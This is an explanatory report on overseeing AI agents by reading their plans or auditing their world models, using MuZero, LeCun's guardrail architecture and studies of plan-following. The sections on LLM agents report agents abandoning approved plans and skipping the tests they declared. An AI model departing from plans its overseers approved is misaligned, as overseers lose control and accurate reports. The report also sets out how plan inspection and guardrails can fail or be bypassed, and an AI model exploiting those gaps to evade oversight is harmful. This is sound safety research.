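# Oversight by inspecting an AI agent's plans or world model, and whether the inspected parts govern its behaviour

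## Agents with separate world models and planners, and what an overseer can read

An AI agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, which change what it observes next. Many agents consist of a single trained network that maps observations straight to actions. Others have a separate *world model*, which predicts what follows from an action, and a *planner*, which uses those predictions to compare courses of action before the agent commits to one. This separation seems useful for safety because the planner leaves a record that a person could read before the agent acts, and the person could also test the world model on situations that have not come up yet.

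Several safety proposals build on this. In *plan inspection*, an overseer (a person, or a program working for one) reads the agent's recorded plan to predict, approve or block what it will do. In a *world-model audit*, the overseer checks what the agent's world model represents and predicts. Other proposals aim for a mathematical proof that the agent's behaviour is safe relative to some model of the world. Reading the agent's own parts helps only if the part labelled "planner" does the planning that determines what the agent does and the part labelled "world model" does the predicting, and training guarantees neither.

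The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agents built on language models now use world models successfully. But the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a language model can serve as both policy and world model, in which case an overseer has no separate world model to inspect.

### A robot at a fork

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical score. For example, a delivery robot carrying a parcel through an office building might come to a fork, where the north corridor reaches the right office in four steps and the south corridor in seven. The robot loses one point for each step, gains ten for a delivery, and loses fifty for bumping into a person. These points are the *reward*. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, or for assigning probabilities to the actions.

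The *return* is the sum of rewards from now on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. The *value* of a situation is the expected return from it under a given policy. With γ = 1 and the north corridor empty, the robot's return is 10 − 4 = 6 for going north and 10 − 7 = 3 for going south. If the north corridor is crowded, and the robot bumps someone on one trip in ten but still delivers the parcel, the expected return from going north drops to 6 − 0.1 × 50 = 1, which makes south the better choice.

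A *model-free* robot learns this by trial and error. It ends up with a policy that amounts to "crowd ahead, turn south", and no part of that policy has to represent a collision. A *model-based* robot also has a world model. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) counts a method as model-based if it uses a model, known or learned, and also learns a general policy or value function. At the fork, such a robot can use its model to simulate going down each corridor, add up the predicted rewards and compare the totals. An *explicit planner* is a component built to make that comparison in steps an overseer can record.

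Both robots turn south when they see a crowd. Someone who watches them from the end of the corridor cannot tell which is which.

An agent can also have a world model without using it to plan when it acts. *Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes decision-time planning, where the agent searches before each move, from background planning, where a policy trains on imaginary experience generated by the model. The Dreamer family of agents uses background planning. At the fork, a Dreamer-style robot would run its policy without any search, so an overseer could audit its model but would have no plan to read. *Interpretable by Design* (2025) criticizes the usual practice of using world models only to simulate trajectories for improving the policy, and proposes building the model as a store of knowledge that people can query directly.

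### MuZero, part by part

MuZero, a game-playing system from the AI laboratory DeepMind, is the standard example of an agent with a learned world model and an explicit planner. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched through future moves with a perfect simulator of the rules, so every position in its search was a real chess or Go position. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces the simulator with neural networks. MuZero plans by alternating between a search procedure and three networks.

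The first component is the encoder, h, which turns the observations so far into a *latent state*, s₀ = h(observations). This is a vector of numbers that the network uses to represent the situation, and the numbers have no meaning fixed in advance. For Atari games, the encoder receives the last 32 screen images and the last 32 actions. The robot's encoder would receive camera images of the fork.

The dynamics network, g, takes a latent state and a candidate action and predicts a reward and the next latent state: (r₁, s₁) = g(s₀, a₁). Because each predicted state can be fed back into g with another action, the search can run for as many imagined steps as it requires without new observations. Together h and g make up the world model.

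The prediction network, (p, v) = f(s), takes any latent state s, real or imagined, and outputs action probabilities p and a value v. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) calls p the *policy prior* to distinguish it from the policy that the complete system follows after searching. In *MuZero Intuition*, Schrittwieser (2020) compares p to a human player's first guess after glancing at the board.

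The last component is the planner, a Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree in which each node is a latent state and each branch is an action. Each simulation starts at the current state and follows the actions with the highest scores, which combine an action's average value so far with the policy prior. When the simulation reaches an untried action, the dynamics network produces a new node and the prediction network evaluates it. The search then uses this evaluation to update the average values along the path.

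Suppose the robot works this way, the north corridor is crowded, and the policy prior favours south. The first simulation tries south. The dynamics network predicts a reward of −1, and the prediction network gives the new state a value of 4 (10 for the delivery minus 1 for each of the six remaining steps), so south gets a score of −1 + 4 = 3. A later simulation tries north and, if the networks have learned well, gives it a score of 1. More of the simulations after that try south. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

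MuZero chooses each action using the visit counts at the root of the search tree, not directly from the values. The probability of an action is proportional to N^(1/T), where N is the number of simulations that tried it and T is a "temperature" that the operator sets. If 38 of 50 simulations went south and 12 north, the robot turns south 76% of the time at T = 1 and about 99% of the time at T = 0.25. An overseer who can read the whole search therefore knows the probability of each move, but can know the move itself in advance only if the robot always takes the most-visited action.

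Schrittwieser and colleagues did not require the world model's latent states to match the true state of the environment, or even to hold enough information to reconstruct the observation. The states only had to support good predictions of reward, value and policy. Researchers call a model *value-equivalent* if it is trained to predict rewards and values correctly, whether or not it gets the environment's states right. In *MuZero*, an account for lay readers, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) defend the choice by arguing that it is more useful to know that an umbrella will keep you dry than to model the pattern of the raindrops. That is a fair point about performance, but an overseer may need information that the model leaves out. If a loose cable in the north corridor carried the same average penalty as the crowd, the robot's model could represent both with one latent state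 and do no worse on anything its training measures. An overseer would want to know which of the two was there, and could not tell from that state.

The original dynamics network is also deterministic, so it makes a single prediction for each action. A one-in-ten chance of losing fifty points would at best appear in the record as an average loss of five. A later variant, Stochastic MuZero, allows for chance events.

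### Why the labels prove nothing

Training adjusts the encoder, the dynamics network and the prediction network together, so that their combined predictions match the rewards, values and search results from actual play. Schrittwieser and colleagues chose joint training because earlier systems learned a representation, then a model, and then planned with it, so the model could not adapt to the needs of planning. But no term in the joint objective enforces the division of labour in the diagram, where the dynamics network models only the environment and the prediction network does all of the evaluating. If the total error falls when the dynamics network's output includes information about which action the agent usually takes, training will strengthen that signal.

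A part's name records what its designer intended, which may differ from what the part does after training. This worry is much older than neural planners. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recalls that in 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized colleagues who named a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" and so assumed what they had to show. He suggested naming the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still found it convincing. The essay *Truly Part of You* quotes a similar test from McDermott, in which programmers replace suggestive names with meaningless symbols and check whether they still admire the system.

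MuZero does better on this test than the programs McDermott criticised would have. If its dynamics network is renamed G0034, the network still receives an action as input and returns a vector and a number, and the search still calls it at every new node, because these connections don't depend on the name. But after the renaming, an overseer has no assurance that the vector describes the building, or that the search ever leads the robot to choose a different action from the one its policy prior favoured.

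### What an overseer could record

Recording a search needs no special technique for interpreting networks. Each branch of MuZero's tree stores five things: how often the search visited it, its average value, its prior probability, the predicted reward and the next latent state. DeepMind's *Mctx*, a public library for searches of this kind, passes the same quantities through its ordinary interface, along with the action that the search proposes. An overseer could keep:

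- **The chosen action sequence.** MuZero outputs one action at a time, so the overseer has to reconstruct a sequence by following the most-visited branches down the tree. Planners of another common type, *model predictive control*, do produce a full sequence, but the agent carries out only the first action and then plans again. In both cases everything after the first step is provisional.
- **The search tree.** It includes the options that lost, such as the robot's 12 simulations of the north corridor. It can also include nonsense. MuZero rules out illegal moves only at the root, and its search may carry on past the end of a game, relying on the networks to have learned that such branches lead nowhere.
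- **The predicted states.** In AlphaZero these are board positions that any player can read. In MuZero they are latent vectors.
- **The value estimates.** Each is one number that stands for everything the agent expects after that point, with no breakdown.

A person could read all the states a planner imagines for a robot in a corridor, since a seven-step trip at 50 simulations a step yields at most 350. A long game of Go at 800 simulations a move yields far more than a person would want to read, so a program would have to read them or pick out the ones that matter.

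### Four conditions for inspection to work

Suppose the overseer reads an artefact, such as the robot's recorded plan, and approves the trip because of it. The approval means little unless the artefact meets four conditions. It has to be *legible*, so that the overseer can work out what its contents stand for, and *accurate*, so that what it predicts is what would happen. It has to be *mediating*, which means that what the robot sees affects what it does through the plan and not by another route. It also has to be *complete*, with nothing decisive left out. Mediation is easy to confuse with completeness, but it concerns the causal path from the artefact to the action rather than what the artefact contains. Any one of the four conditions can fail while the other three hold.

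If the robot uses latent states like MuZero's, the overseer sees only a few thousand numbers and cannot tell from them that there are people in the north corridor. This is true even if the vectors encode that fact and every other relevant one, the robot's predictions all come true, and its search determines every turn it makes.

Now suppose the plan is written in plain words: "North corridor empty, four steps, deliver." The plan covers the whole trip, and the robot goes north because of it. But a group has just come out of a meeting room, and the world model missed them. The overseer predicted the robot's route correctly but still approved a plan that led to a collision, and the plan's only fault was that it wrongly described the corridor as empty.

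It is harder to notice when the mediating condition fails. For example, a reactive policy might drive the robot's wheels directly from the camera images, using the learned rule "crowd ahead, turn south". A separate planner processes the same images and writes "North is crowded, going south, seven steps." The plan is clear and true, and it includes the fact that the turn depended on. Yet the robot would still turn south if someone deleted the plan or changed it to "north". The plan matches the robot's movements because the planner and the policy were trained on the same situations, so the two may differ in an unfamiliar one.

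A robot that plans only two steps ahead might produce the plan "Turn south, go forward to the bend." It carries out both steps, its prediction is right, and the plan does control the wheels. The robot chooses this plan because its value network gives the bend a high score, and the score is high because the quickest way on from there cuts through a busy kitchen. An overseer who reads the plan sees two harmless steps but can't see the reason for taking them, because the kitchen isn't in the plan.

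Real failures will often break several conditions at once, and not every use of inspection needs all four. An overseer who can read the robot's world model can predict which corridor it will take even if the model is inaccurate, because the robot acts on what it believes. But to predict whether anyone will get hurt, the overseer needs the model to be accurate.

Mediation, meaning whether the plan actually governs the robot's actions, is harder to check than legibility or accuracy. An overseer can see when a plan is illegible and can compare its predictions with what happened afterwards. But even if plan and action agree on a hundred trips, the same agreement would be expected from the robot with the reactive policy. Telling the cases apart requires an intervention, such as changing the plan and checking whether the robot's movement changes.

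### The agent's model and the overseer's model

The world models discussed so far are inside the agent, but some of the best-known safety proposals use the term for a model outside it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components: a world model, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a probability bound showing that the AI system meets the specification according to the model. This world model belongs to the people doing the checking. In this report, a *verification model* means a world model that the overseer or verifier holds, separate from anything inside the agent.

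For the robot, the verification model might be the building manager's floor plan and hourly counts of people in each corridor. The specification might require the chance of bumping someone on any trip to stay below 1%. When the robot proposes to go north at noon, the verifier calculates a 10% risk from the manager's figures and rejects the proposal, without inspecting the robot's internals. Dalrymple and colleagues state that their approach does not depend on how developers produced the core AI system, and that the guarantee can hold even if that system remains uninterpretable.

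The guarantee now depends on the verification model, which must be accurate and clear enough for people to understand and trust. Dalrymple and colleagues also require it to cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification. If the floor plan leaves out a new glass door, the robot can break the door even though the proof is valid. Mistakes in the robot's own world model no longer matter in the same way, because the robot is refused the north corridor whether or not its model includes the crowd there.

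A verification model gives the likely effects of an action but not the agent's reason for choosing it. The agent's own model and plan might supply that reason, provided the four conditions hold. Some schemes combine the two kinds of checking, and what the verifier receives then matters a lot. If it checks the commands that go to the robot's wheels, errors in the robot's internal labels don't affect the check. If it checks the robot's recorded plan, the proof covers the plan, and whether it also covers the robot's behaviour depends on mediation.

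## Approving or predicting actions by reading the agent's plan

Plan inspection happens after an agent has produced a candidate plan and before it acts. The delivery robot at the fork might propose going north and record the four states that its world model predicts along the way. The overseer checks this record against rules, such as a ban on coming within a metre of anyone, and either approves the plan or blocks it and makes the robot plan again. The overseer can also let the robot carry on and use the plan as a forecast, for example to warn people in the north corridor that the robot is coming.

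A plan has to meet a higher standard for approval than for forecasting, because the overseer is also accepting the predicted consequences. If the overseer rejects a plan, it matters less how well the plan reflected the robot's inner workings, because a robot that can't move without permission stays where it is. The danger is that the overseer approves a plan that looks safe but poorly predicts the trip.

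If the robot replans after every step, the overseer can check each new plan, which takes seven checks on the south route. Or the overseer can approve the whole route once and have a program stop the robot if a later plan departs from it.

People who use software agents already do something similar. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which the user and the agent draft a plan together, and the agent starts work only when the user accepts it. The system's designers hoped that this would let people watch the agent less closely afterwards. They acknowledge that the displayed plan does not match the agent's internal representation, and require only that the user's edits can be translated into the agent's own plan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, lists such "co-planning" as one of four kinds of oversight work, along with giving agents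 instructions in advance, monitoring them in real time and reviewing the results.

### Guardrails inside the planner

Nobody can read every plan of a robot that replans several times a second. One response is to build the check into the planner, so that the agent scores its own predicted plans for safety while it chooses among them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then at Meta, set out the best-known design of this kind. The architecture that LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed plans as follows:

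1. A perception module turns observations into a representation of the current state, s[0].
2. An "actor" module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The agent's own world model predicts the states that would follow, s[1] to s[T].
4. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, C(s[t]), and adds these up.
5. The actor revises the sequence to lower the total, repeating the simulation as often as it needs to.
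6. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, and starts again.

The cost of a state has two parts, C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s). Designers hard-wire the intrinsic cost, IC, and training cannot change it. The critic, TC, learns to predict future intrinsic costs. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) compares changes in the critic to the influence of culture, norms and other people. Suppose the robot's intrinsic cost is 1 for each step and 50 for a collision, and its world model predicts a 10% chance of a collision in the north corridor. The north route then has an expected cost of 9, with 4 for steps and 5 for the collision risk. The south route has a cost of 7, so the robot goes south.

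*Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a set of slides for a lecture at Harvard, separates the task objective, which measures the distance from the goal, from a "guardrail objective", whose fixed terms are meant to ensure safety. The agent applies the guardrail terms to the entire predicted trajectory, so a route through a crowd scores badly even if it reaches the goal. When a high-level planner chooses the route and a lower-level one chooses the movements, each level has its own guardrails. The agent can also plan for the worst case instead of the average. A robot that did this would avoid a corridor where a collision was possible if another corridor was clear.

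LeCun contrasts this with language models, which developers try to make safe by fine-tuning. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he expects objective-driven systems with built-in guardrails to be safe by construction, and compares engineering them to engineering aircraft. He has kept to the main idea, and Brown University (2026) reported his warning that choosing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous". In the conversation *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discussed planning as a search for actions that lead to a desired state, but did not discuss guardrails.

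The design has an advantage over a separate reviewer because the safety score helps choose the plan. But a guardrail term can respond only to what the world model predicts. If the model puts the chance of a collision too low, at 2%, the total for going north is 4 + 1 = 5, and the robot walks into the crowd even though the guardrail is still in place. The designers also have to write a fixed rule that recognizes a person in a learned representation, whose meaning may change as training continues.

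The intrinsic cost in the 2022 paper is also less fixed than the word "immutable" suggests. It is a weighted sum, IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …, and a "configurator" module sets the weights to suit the task. Training can't alter the collision term itself, but a configurator that cut its weight to a fifth would send the robot north, as the bad prediction did. The forum essay *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* notes that LeCun doesn't specify what the guardrail terms would be or how the configurator would learn to adjust them. According to the essay, such an agent should still be much easier to interpret, because it would plan explicitly with a world model that only predicts. But LeCun's design doesn't guarantee that the world model would only predict, since the cost module's training signal can flow back into it.

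The largest gap, which LeCun describes openly, is that the agent can also act without planning. The six steps above are Mode-2. In Mode-1, a reactive policy chooses the action directly from the perceived state, without using the world model or the cost. LeCun includes Mode-1 because planning takes a lot of computation and the agent has only one world model, which it can use for only one complex task at a time. The agent trains the policy to imitate the plans that Mode-2 produced. A robot that had planned its way around crowds for a month might acquire the rule "crowd ahead, turn south", and with ordinary crowds the rule would have the same effect as the guardrail. If the robot then met a wet floor for the first time in Mode-1, no guardrail cost would influence its next move. The agent may still predict the next state in this mode, but it uses the prediction to improve the world model, not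 to veto the action.

### Looking for errors in a search tree

Guardrails cover only the dangers their designers thought of. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, ICAPS 2022) gave human reviewers a way to look for errors in an agent's plans before deployment. The agent played Tug-of-War, a two-player strategy game in which each player buys buildings every 30 seconds. The buildings produce troops that march down one of two lanes and attack the enemy's base.

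The agent had three learned components. A transition model predicted the state of the game 30 seconds later, an action ranker picked the purchases worth considering, and a value function estimated the chance of winning. A minimax search, which assumes the opponent will choose the most damaging reply, used all three to look two moves ahead. Each state in the search tree was a list of readable quantities, such as troop numbers and the health of each base.

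A single tree could contain over a thousand predicted transitions, so instead of reading each one, the reviewers wrote rules describing things a correct prediction should never contain and used a database query to find every match. One rule covered bases that gained health, which the game does not allow. Other rules tested symmetry: the reviewers swapped the two lanes in the input and checked whether the prediction swapped too, which let them test situations that had never come up in play.

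The developers first tried this on one game that the agent had lost, which included 29 decisions and 103,520 predicted transitions. In 26,540 of those transitions, about a quarter, the agent predicted that the enemy's top base would gain more than a trivial amount of health. In 663 predicted states, the agent had a type of troop called an immortal but no building that could produce one, and 611 of these states came from its last decision before defeat.

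Seven graduate students then tried the method in two-hour sessions. They had taken a course in reinforcement learning but had never seen the agent or the game. They wrote 126 rules. The researchers judged 98 to be logically sound, 12 to be reasonable grounds for suspicion and 16 to be mistaken. About two thirds of the usable rules were original, and some took forms the researchers had not considered. This is encouraging for plan inspection, because people with half an hour of instruction found real errors in the agent's reasoning.

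Lam and colleagues kept the task manageable by assuming that the agent's planning algorithm was sound. If the search combines its inputs correctly, every mistake must come from the learned components, and reviewers can check the predictions without working out how the search weighed them. This was reasonable for Tug-of-War, where the minimax search picks the move. But the approach also assumes that the search determines the action, and an overseer of a less transparent agent needs to find out whether it does. A robot could pass all these checks even if a reactive policy drove its wheels and the planner only produced reports.

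Even a sound search can leave out good moves. The Tug-of-War agent sometimes had thousands of possible purchases, and its ranker cut them to 20 or fewer before the search compared them. A reviewer could find impossible predictions in the tree but could not see any good moves the ranker had discarded. The method also requires states that people can read. Lam and colleagues excluded MuZero and similar agents because nobody had a reliable way to translate their latent states into quantities for use in rules.

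The study counted bad predictions but did not test which ones changed the agent's moves. The agent won 80% to 90% of its games against a range of model-free opponents, so many of the errors may have been harmless. The developers had also picked a game the agent lost, where errors might be unusually common.

### Forecasting the next five actions

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) gives the most direct measurement of how well plans predict behaviour. It tested four agents on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. After training each agent, the researchers held its policy fixed and trained a separate neural network, the predictor, to forecast the agent's next five actions from the current state and the action it was taking. A forecast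 was correct only if all five actions were right. The researchers then also gave the predictor part of the agent's internal computation, and compared its accuracy with and without this information on a separate set of levels.

| Agent | How it chooses actions | What the predictor received |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Tree search with a learned world model | The imagined sequence that the search visited most |
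| Thinker | Explicit planning with a learned world model | All the sequences it imagined |
| DRC | No world model or explicit planner, but behaves as if it plans | The hidden states of its recurrent network |
| IMPALA | No world model, and no planning-like behaviour | The last layer of its convolutional network |

Access to MuZero's plan raised the share of five-action forecasts that the predictor got entirely right from 40% to 87%. If errors on the five actions were independent, accuracy on each action would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans also helped a great deal, DRC's hidden states helped moderately, and IMPALA's activations made little difference. The DRC result fits a later finding in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that this agent does not plan by forming a sequence of actions to carry out in order.

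Chung and colleagues also asked the predictor whether the agent would step on a particular blue tile within five steps. Plans from MuZero and Thinker again improved the forecasts significantly, but the internal states of DRC and IMPALA did not help. The researchers think DRC and IMPALA probably ignored the tile. An imagined route can show where the agent is going whether or not what is there matters to the agent's goal. The tile test may be the more important one for oversight, because many of the events an overseer worries about will be irrelevant to the agent's goal.

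However, Chung and colleagues trained the world model in these experiments with an extra loss for reconstructing the puzzle's raw states, which the original MuZero does not have. A predictor could read the imagined actions without this loss, but the blue-tile forecasts also depended on where those actions led. The latent states of a standard MuZero might be much less useful for predicting that.

#### Reading the plan or simulating the agent

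Chung and colleagues also tested predicting behaviour by simulation. They trained a world model for the overseer, ran DRC and IMPALA inside it, and gave the simulated results to the predictor. They compare this to watching an animal in an artificial environment, and reading internal states to recording from its brain. With an accurate world model of Sokoban, simulation predicted the actions of DRC and IMPALA better than plan reading predicted those of MuZero and Thinker.

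The researchers then made the world models worse in three ways, by using a smaller network for the world model, making the environment random, and hiding part of its state. Plan reading generally held up better than simulation. Chung and colleagues attribute this to training, because an agent that plans with an imperfect model can learn to allow for the model's errors, but DRC and IMPALA had no practice at acting inside a faulty simulation.

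An overseer with a faithful simulation of the building could therefore run the robot's policy in it and would not need the plan. The plan is most useful when the simulation is poor, as it usually is outside a puzzle game.

#### What 87% accuracy supports

The experiment is good evidence that plans can forecast actions, but it does not show that the plans caused those actions. The predictor received the action MuZero was currently taking and had to forecast the next five. MuZero runs a new search before each move, so the recorded plan did not select any of those five. The old plan and the later actions came from the same networks in nearly the same situation, so they could agree even if the search merely repeated what the policy prior already favoured. Only an intervention on the plan could distinguish this from a causal effect.

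This kind of accuracy also measures how much information a plan contains, not whether a person could take the plan at face value. If MuZero's plans had consistently swapped left and right, the predictor would have learned to swap them back and could have scored just as well, but a human overseer taking the same plans at face value would have expected a right move whenever the agent was going left, and vice versa.

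The test levels were new to the predictor, but they were still Sokoban levels, and the predictor had learned how plans relate to actions in that game. An overseer most wants to know what an agent will do in situations unlike its training, where that relationship might not hold. The degraded world models test robustness to poor predictions, and the planning agents could adapt to those. Chung and colleagues list more varied environments and other algorithms as future work.

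### Plans written by language-model agents

By 2026, research on whether agents follow their plans had largely moved to language models. These models can write plans in ordinary sentences that people can easily read, but they don't necessarily follow those plans.

Coding agents often receive a plan in their instructions, but the software does not enforce it. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix bugs. The runs covered four models and eight variations of the plan. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch.

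Their compliance score is the geometric mean of three numbers: the share of planned phases that occur, the share that occur in the right order, and a term that falls when the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits the patch without testing it scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63. An overseer who approved the plan because it included testing therefore couldn't rely on such a score as evidence that the agent had tested the patch.

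Compliance varied between models. Devstral-small kept to the planned order but added other phases, and GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. Average compliance fell by 13% on a harder set of problems. Reminding the agents of the plan every five steps reduced violations, which suggests that the plan had some influence on their behaviour. But when Liu and colleagues removed the plan, the agents used workflows from their training that partly overlapped with it, so some of the apparent compliance would have occurred anyway.

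Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, studied plans that the agents wrote themselves, which are closer to what an overseer would inspect. After writing a plan, the agent chose one action at a time, with the plan available as text. A rule-based checker then tested whether the agent had carried out all the checkable steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

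Across household tasks, web tasks and software repair, agents kept to the plan in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. On another web benchmark, they did so in 42% to 68% of runs. Agents kept to longer plans less often. In the household tasks, they kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

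These percentages are rough. On a sample of 100 runs, the checker's agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the annotators agreed with each other at only 0.35. This study and Liu and colleagues' also used smaller or older models, and the strongest current models may follow plans more closely. Still, approving a ten-step plan gives little control over an agent that abandons the plan by the sixth step.

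The apparent quality of a plan was also a poor predictor of success. On the household tasks, a language model graded the plans from 0 to 3, and the correlation between grade and success was never stronger than 0.18. Many plans scored near the top of the scale, which would weaken any correlation. But with DeepSeek-V4, the plans averaged 2.84 and the agent succeeded only 48% of the time.

Oota and colleagues had a separate program control execution so that the agent could not abandon the structure of its plan. With the best of these controllers, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on the household tasks rose from 48% to 92%. That controller carries out several candidate plans and keeps the most promising result, so extra attempts probably account for some of the gain. It would also be awkward to combine with advance approval, because the overseer would have to approve every candidate, including those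 whose results the agent later discards. Controllers that follow a single plan avoid this problem, but the language model still chooses the individual actions within each step, so an overseer who approves "find the key" has not seen how the agent will look for it.

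## Auditing a world model whose internal states also encode policy and value

An overseer who reads a plan learns about one trip. The overseer may also want to know what the robot's world model would predict in situations no plan has covered yet, such as a child running into the corridor. Auditing the world model means checking such predictions for errors, if possible before the robot starts work.

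An auditor can inspect a world model by decoding its latent states. The auditor usually trains a small network called a *probe* to estimate a known quantity, such as the number of people ahead, from the latent vector. A *decoder* reconstructs the whole camera image. The auditor can also test the model's predictions by letting the robot drive ten steps, feeding the same ten actions into the model, and checking whether the predicted states match the ones the robot reached. Finally, the auditor can use the model to predict outcomes that nobody wants to cause, for example by feeding in "full speed ahead" with a crowd in view and decoding the predicted states.

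All of this assumes that the latent states describe the building, which MuZero's training does not require.

### A model that plans perfectly and ignores a broken vase

Suppose the robot has to cross a lobby with a vase in it. Cutting straight across takes two steps and breaks the vase, while going round takes four steps and leaves it whole. Both routes end at the far door, one step from the office. The robot earns ten points for reaching the office and loses one point per step, and the reward ignores the vase. With γ = 1, the value at the far door is therefore 10 − 1 = 9 whether or not the vase is broken. Cutting across returns −2 + 9 = 7, and going round returns −4 + 9 = 5.

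Suppose the world model represents both lobbies with the same latent state and gives it a value of 9. The planner still computes returns of 7 and 5, so it always picks the route with the higher return. But an auditor can't use this model to find out whether the vase survives the shortcut, because no probe or decoder can distinguish two identical vectors.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made precise the sense in which such a model is correct. Their definition uses the *Bellman update*, which scores a state by looking one step ahead:

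T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γv(s′)]

Here the policy π chooses the action a, the model supplies the reward r and the next state s′, and v is any function that assigns a number to each state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same T_π v for every policy π and function v in those sets.

If each route across the lobby counts as a single action and v is the robot's true value function, the correct updates are 7 for cutting across and 5 for going round, and the merged model gets both right. The auditor's question can be represented by another function, u, which is 1 if the vase is whole and 0 if it is broken. With u in place of v, the correct updates are −2 + 0 = −2 for cutting across and −4 + 1 = −3 for going round. The merged model doesn't distinguish the lobbies, so it has to use the same average of u, call it q, after either route,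 which gives −2 + q and −4 + q. No value of q makes both correct, so the model is value equivalent for the robot's purposes but not for the auditor's.

Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies and functions shrinks the class of value-equivalent models until only the true model remains. Training that supplies only value functions may not narrow the class that far. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) studied models that only have to give each policy in a set its correct value. Even if the set contains every possible policy, such models can ignore any feature that value doesn't depend on, yet planning optimally with one of them gives an optimal policy in the real environment. The paper also shows that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's training loss reduces an upper bound on a model's error under this value-based standard.

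The merged lobby fully meets the standard. A model that represented the vase but wrongly predicted that it would survive the shortcut would also meet it, because the standard doesn't constrain how irrelevant features behave. An auditor would find this error harder to notice than a missing vase.

These results describe what training allows a model to leave out, but a real network may keep details it doesn't need. The model would also need to represent the vase if it affected the reward, for example if the broken pieces slowed the robot's wheels.

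Training on more goals can remove the ambiguity. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn values for many reward functions and have no separate world model. They worked backwards from the values to find an environment consistent with them. In a finite, deterministic environment, one goal is usually enough to identify the true dynamics, provided no two states have the same reward and value. If the environment is random, the agent needs at least as many goals as there are states, though in practice fewer sometimes sufficed. With a simulated two-jointed arm, four position goals gave a model accurate enough to plan for speed goals, which the agent had never trained on.

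The two lobbies fail the proviso as long as every goal is a delivery. If some of the robot's training goals had included keeping the lobby tidy, its values would have had to differ between the two lobbies. A robot with varied training may therefore be easier to audit than one trained on a single kind of task. Even then, the extracted model is the auditor's reconstruction, and its accuracy doesn't show that the agent uses anything like it when it acts.

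### How policy information gets into MuZero's latent states

Missing information is one problem for an auditor. Extra information is another, and MuZero's training objective gives a reason to expect it. From a recorded situation, Schrittwieser and colleagues run the dynamics network forward for K = 5 steps, using the actions that the agent really took, and minimize

loss = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + lᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + lᵖ(πₖ, pₖ) ] + c‖θ‖²

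The last term discourages large network weights. The other three compare a prediction with a target at each step k:

- **Reward.** The target for the predicted reward rₖ is the reward uₖ that the agent received.
- **Value.** The target for vₖ is zₖ, the return that followed. In board games this is the final result. In Atari it is the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of the rest.
- **Policy.** The target for the action probabilities pₖ is πₖ, the share of simulations that the search gave each action when the agent reached that point.

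Training adjusts all the networks together, so an error in pₖ also changes the dynamics network that produced sₖ and the encoder before it. The dynamics network therefore learns to pass on information that helps predict the search's next choice. The value target also depends on how the agent usually acts, because it reflects the rewards the agent collects that way.

When the robot that turns south at the sight of a crowd sees one, its latent state could represent the crowd, and the prediction network could compute the turn from that. Alternatively, the encoder could compute the turn and include a signal for "about to turn south" in the latent state. Both give the same loss. A latent state is *policy-laden* if it carries information about what the agent tends to do as well as about the environment.

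An ordinary probe can't easily detect this. If crowds and southward turns always occur together in the test data, a probe trained to find crowds may be detecting the turn instead. A probe for the turn would also succeed on a latent state that only described the crowd, since the crowd determines the turn. To tell what the state encodes, an auditor needs cases where one occurs without the other, for instance by showing the robot a crowd when the south corridor is locked.

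### Does the door close, or does the robot close it?

The same ambiguity affects predictions. Suppose the robot often drives through a fire door, and an auditor decodes the state its world model predicts two steps ahead as "the door will be closed." The prediction may reflect a fact about the door, which could have a spring that closes it, or the robot's habit of pushing the door shut behind it. If the robot has pushed the door shut on every trip, its experience fits both explanations.

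The difference matters if the robot's battery dies in the doorway. The auditor can feed the model an unusual sequence of actions, in which the robot drives through and carries on without pushing the door. If the predicted state changes to "open", the model has linked the closing to the push. If it stays "closed", the model may have learned that the door has a spring, or it may predict a closed door after every trip, whatever the robot does. The auditor can find out which by making the robot leave the door alone once and watching what happens, or by consulting a verification model that includes the door.

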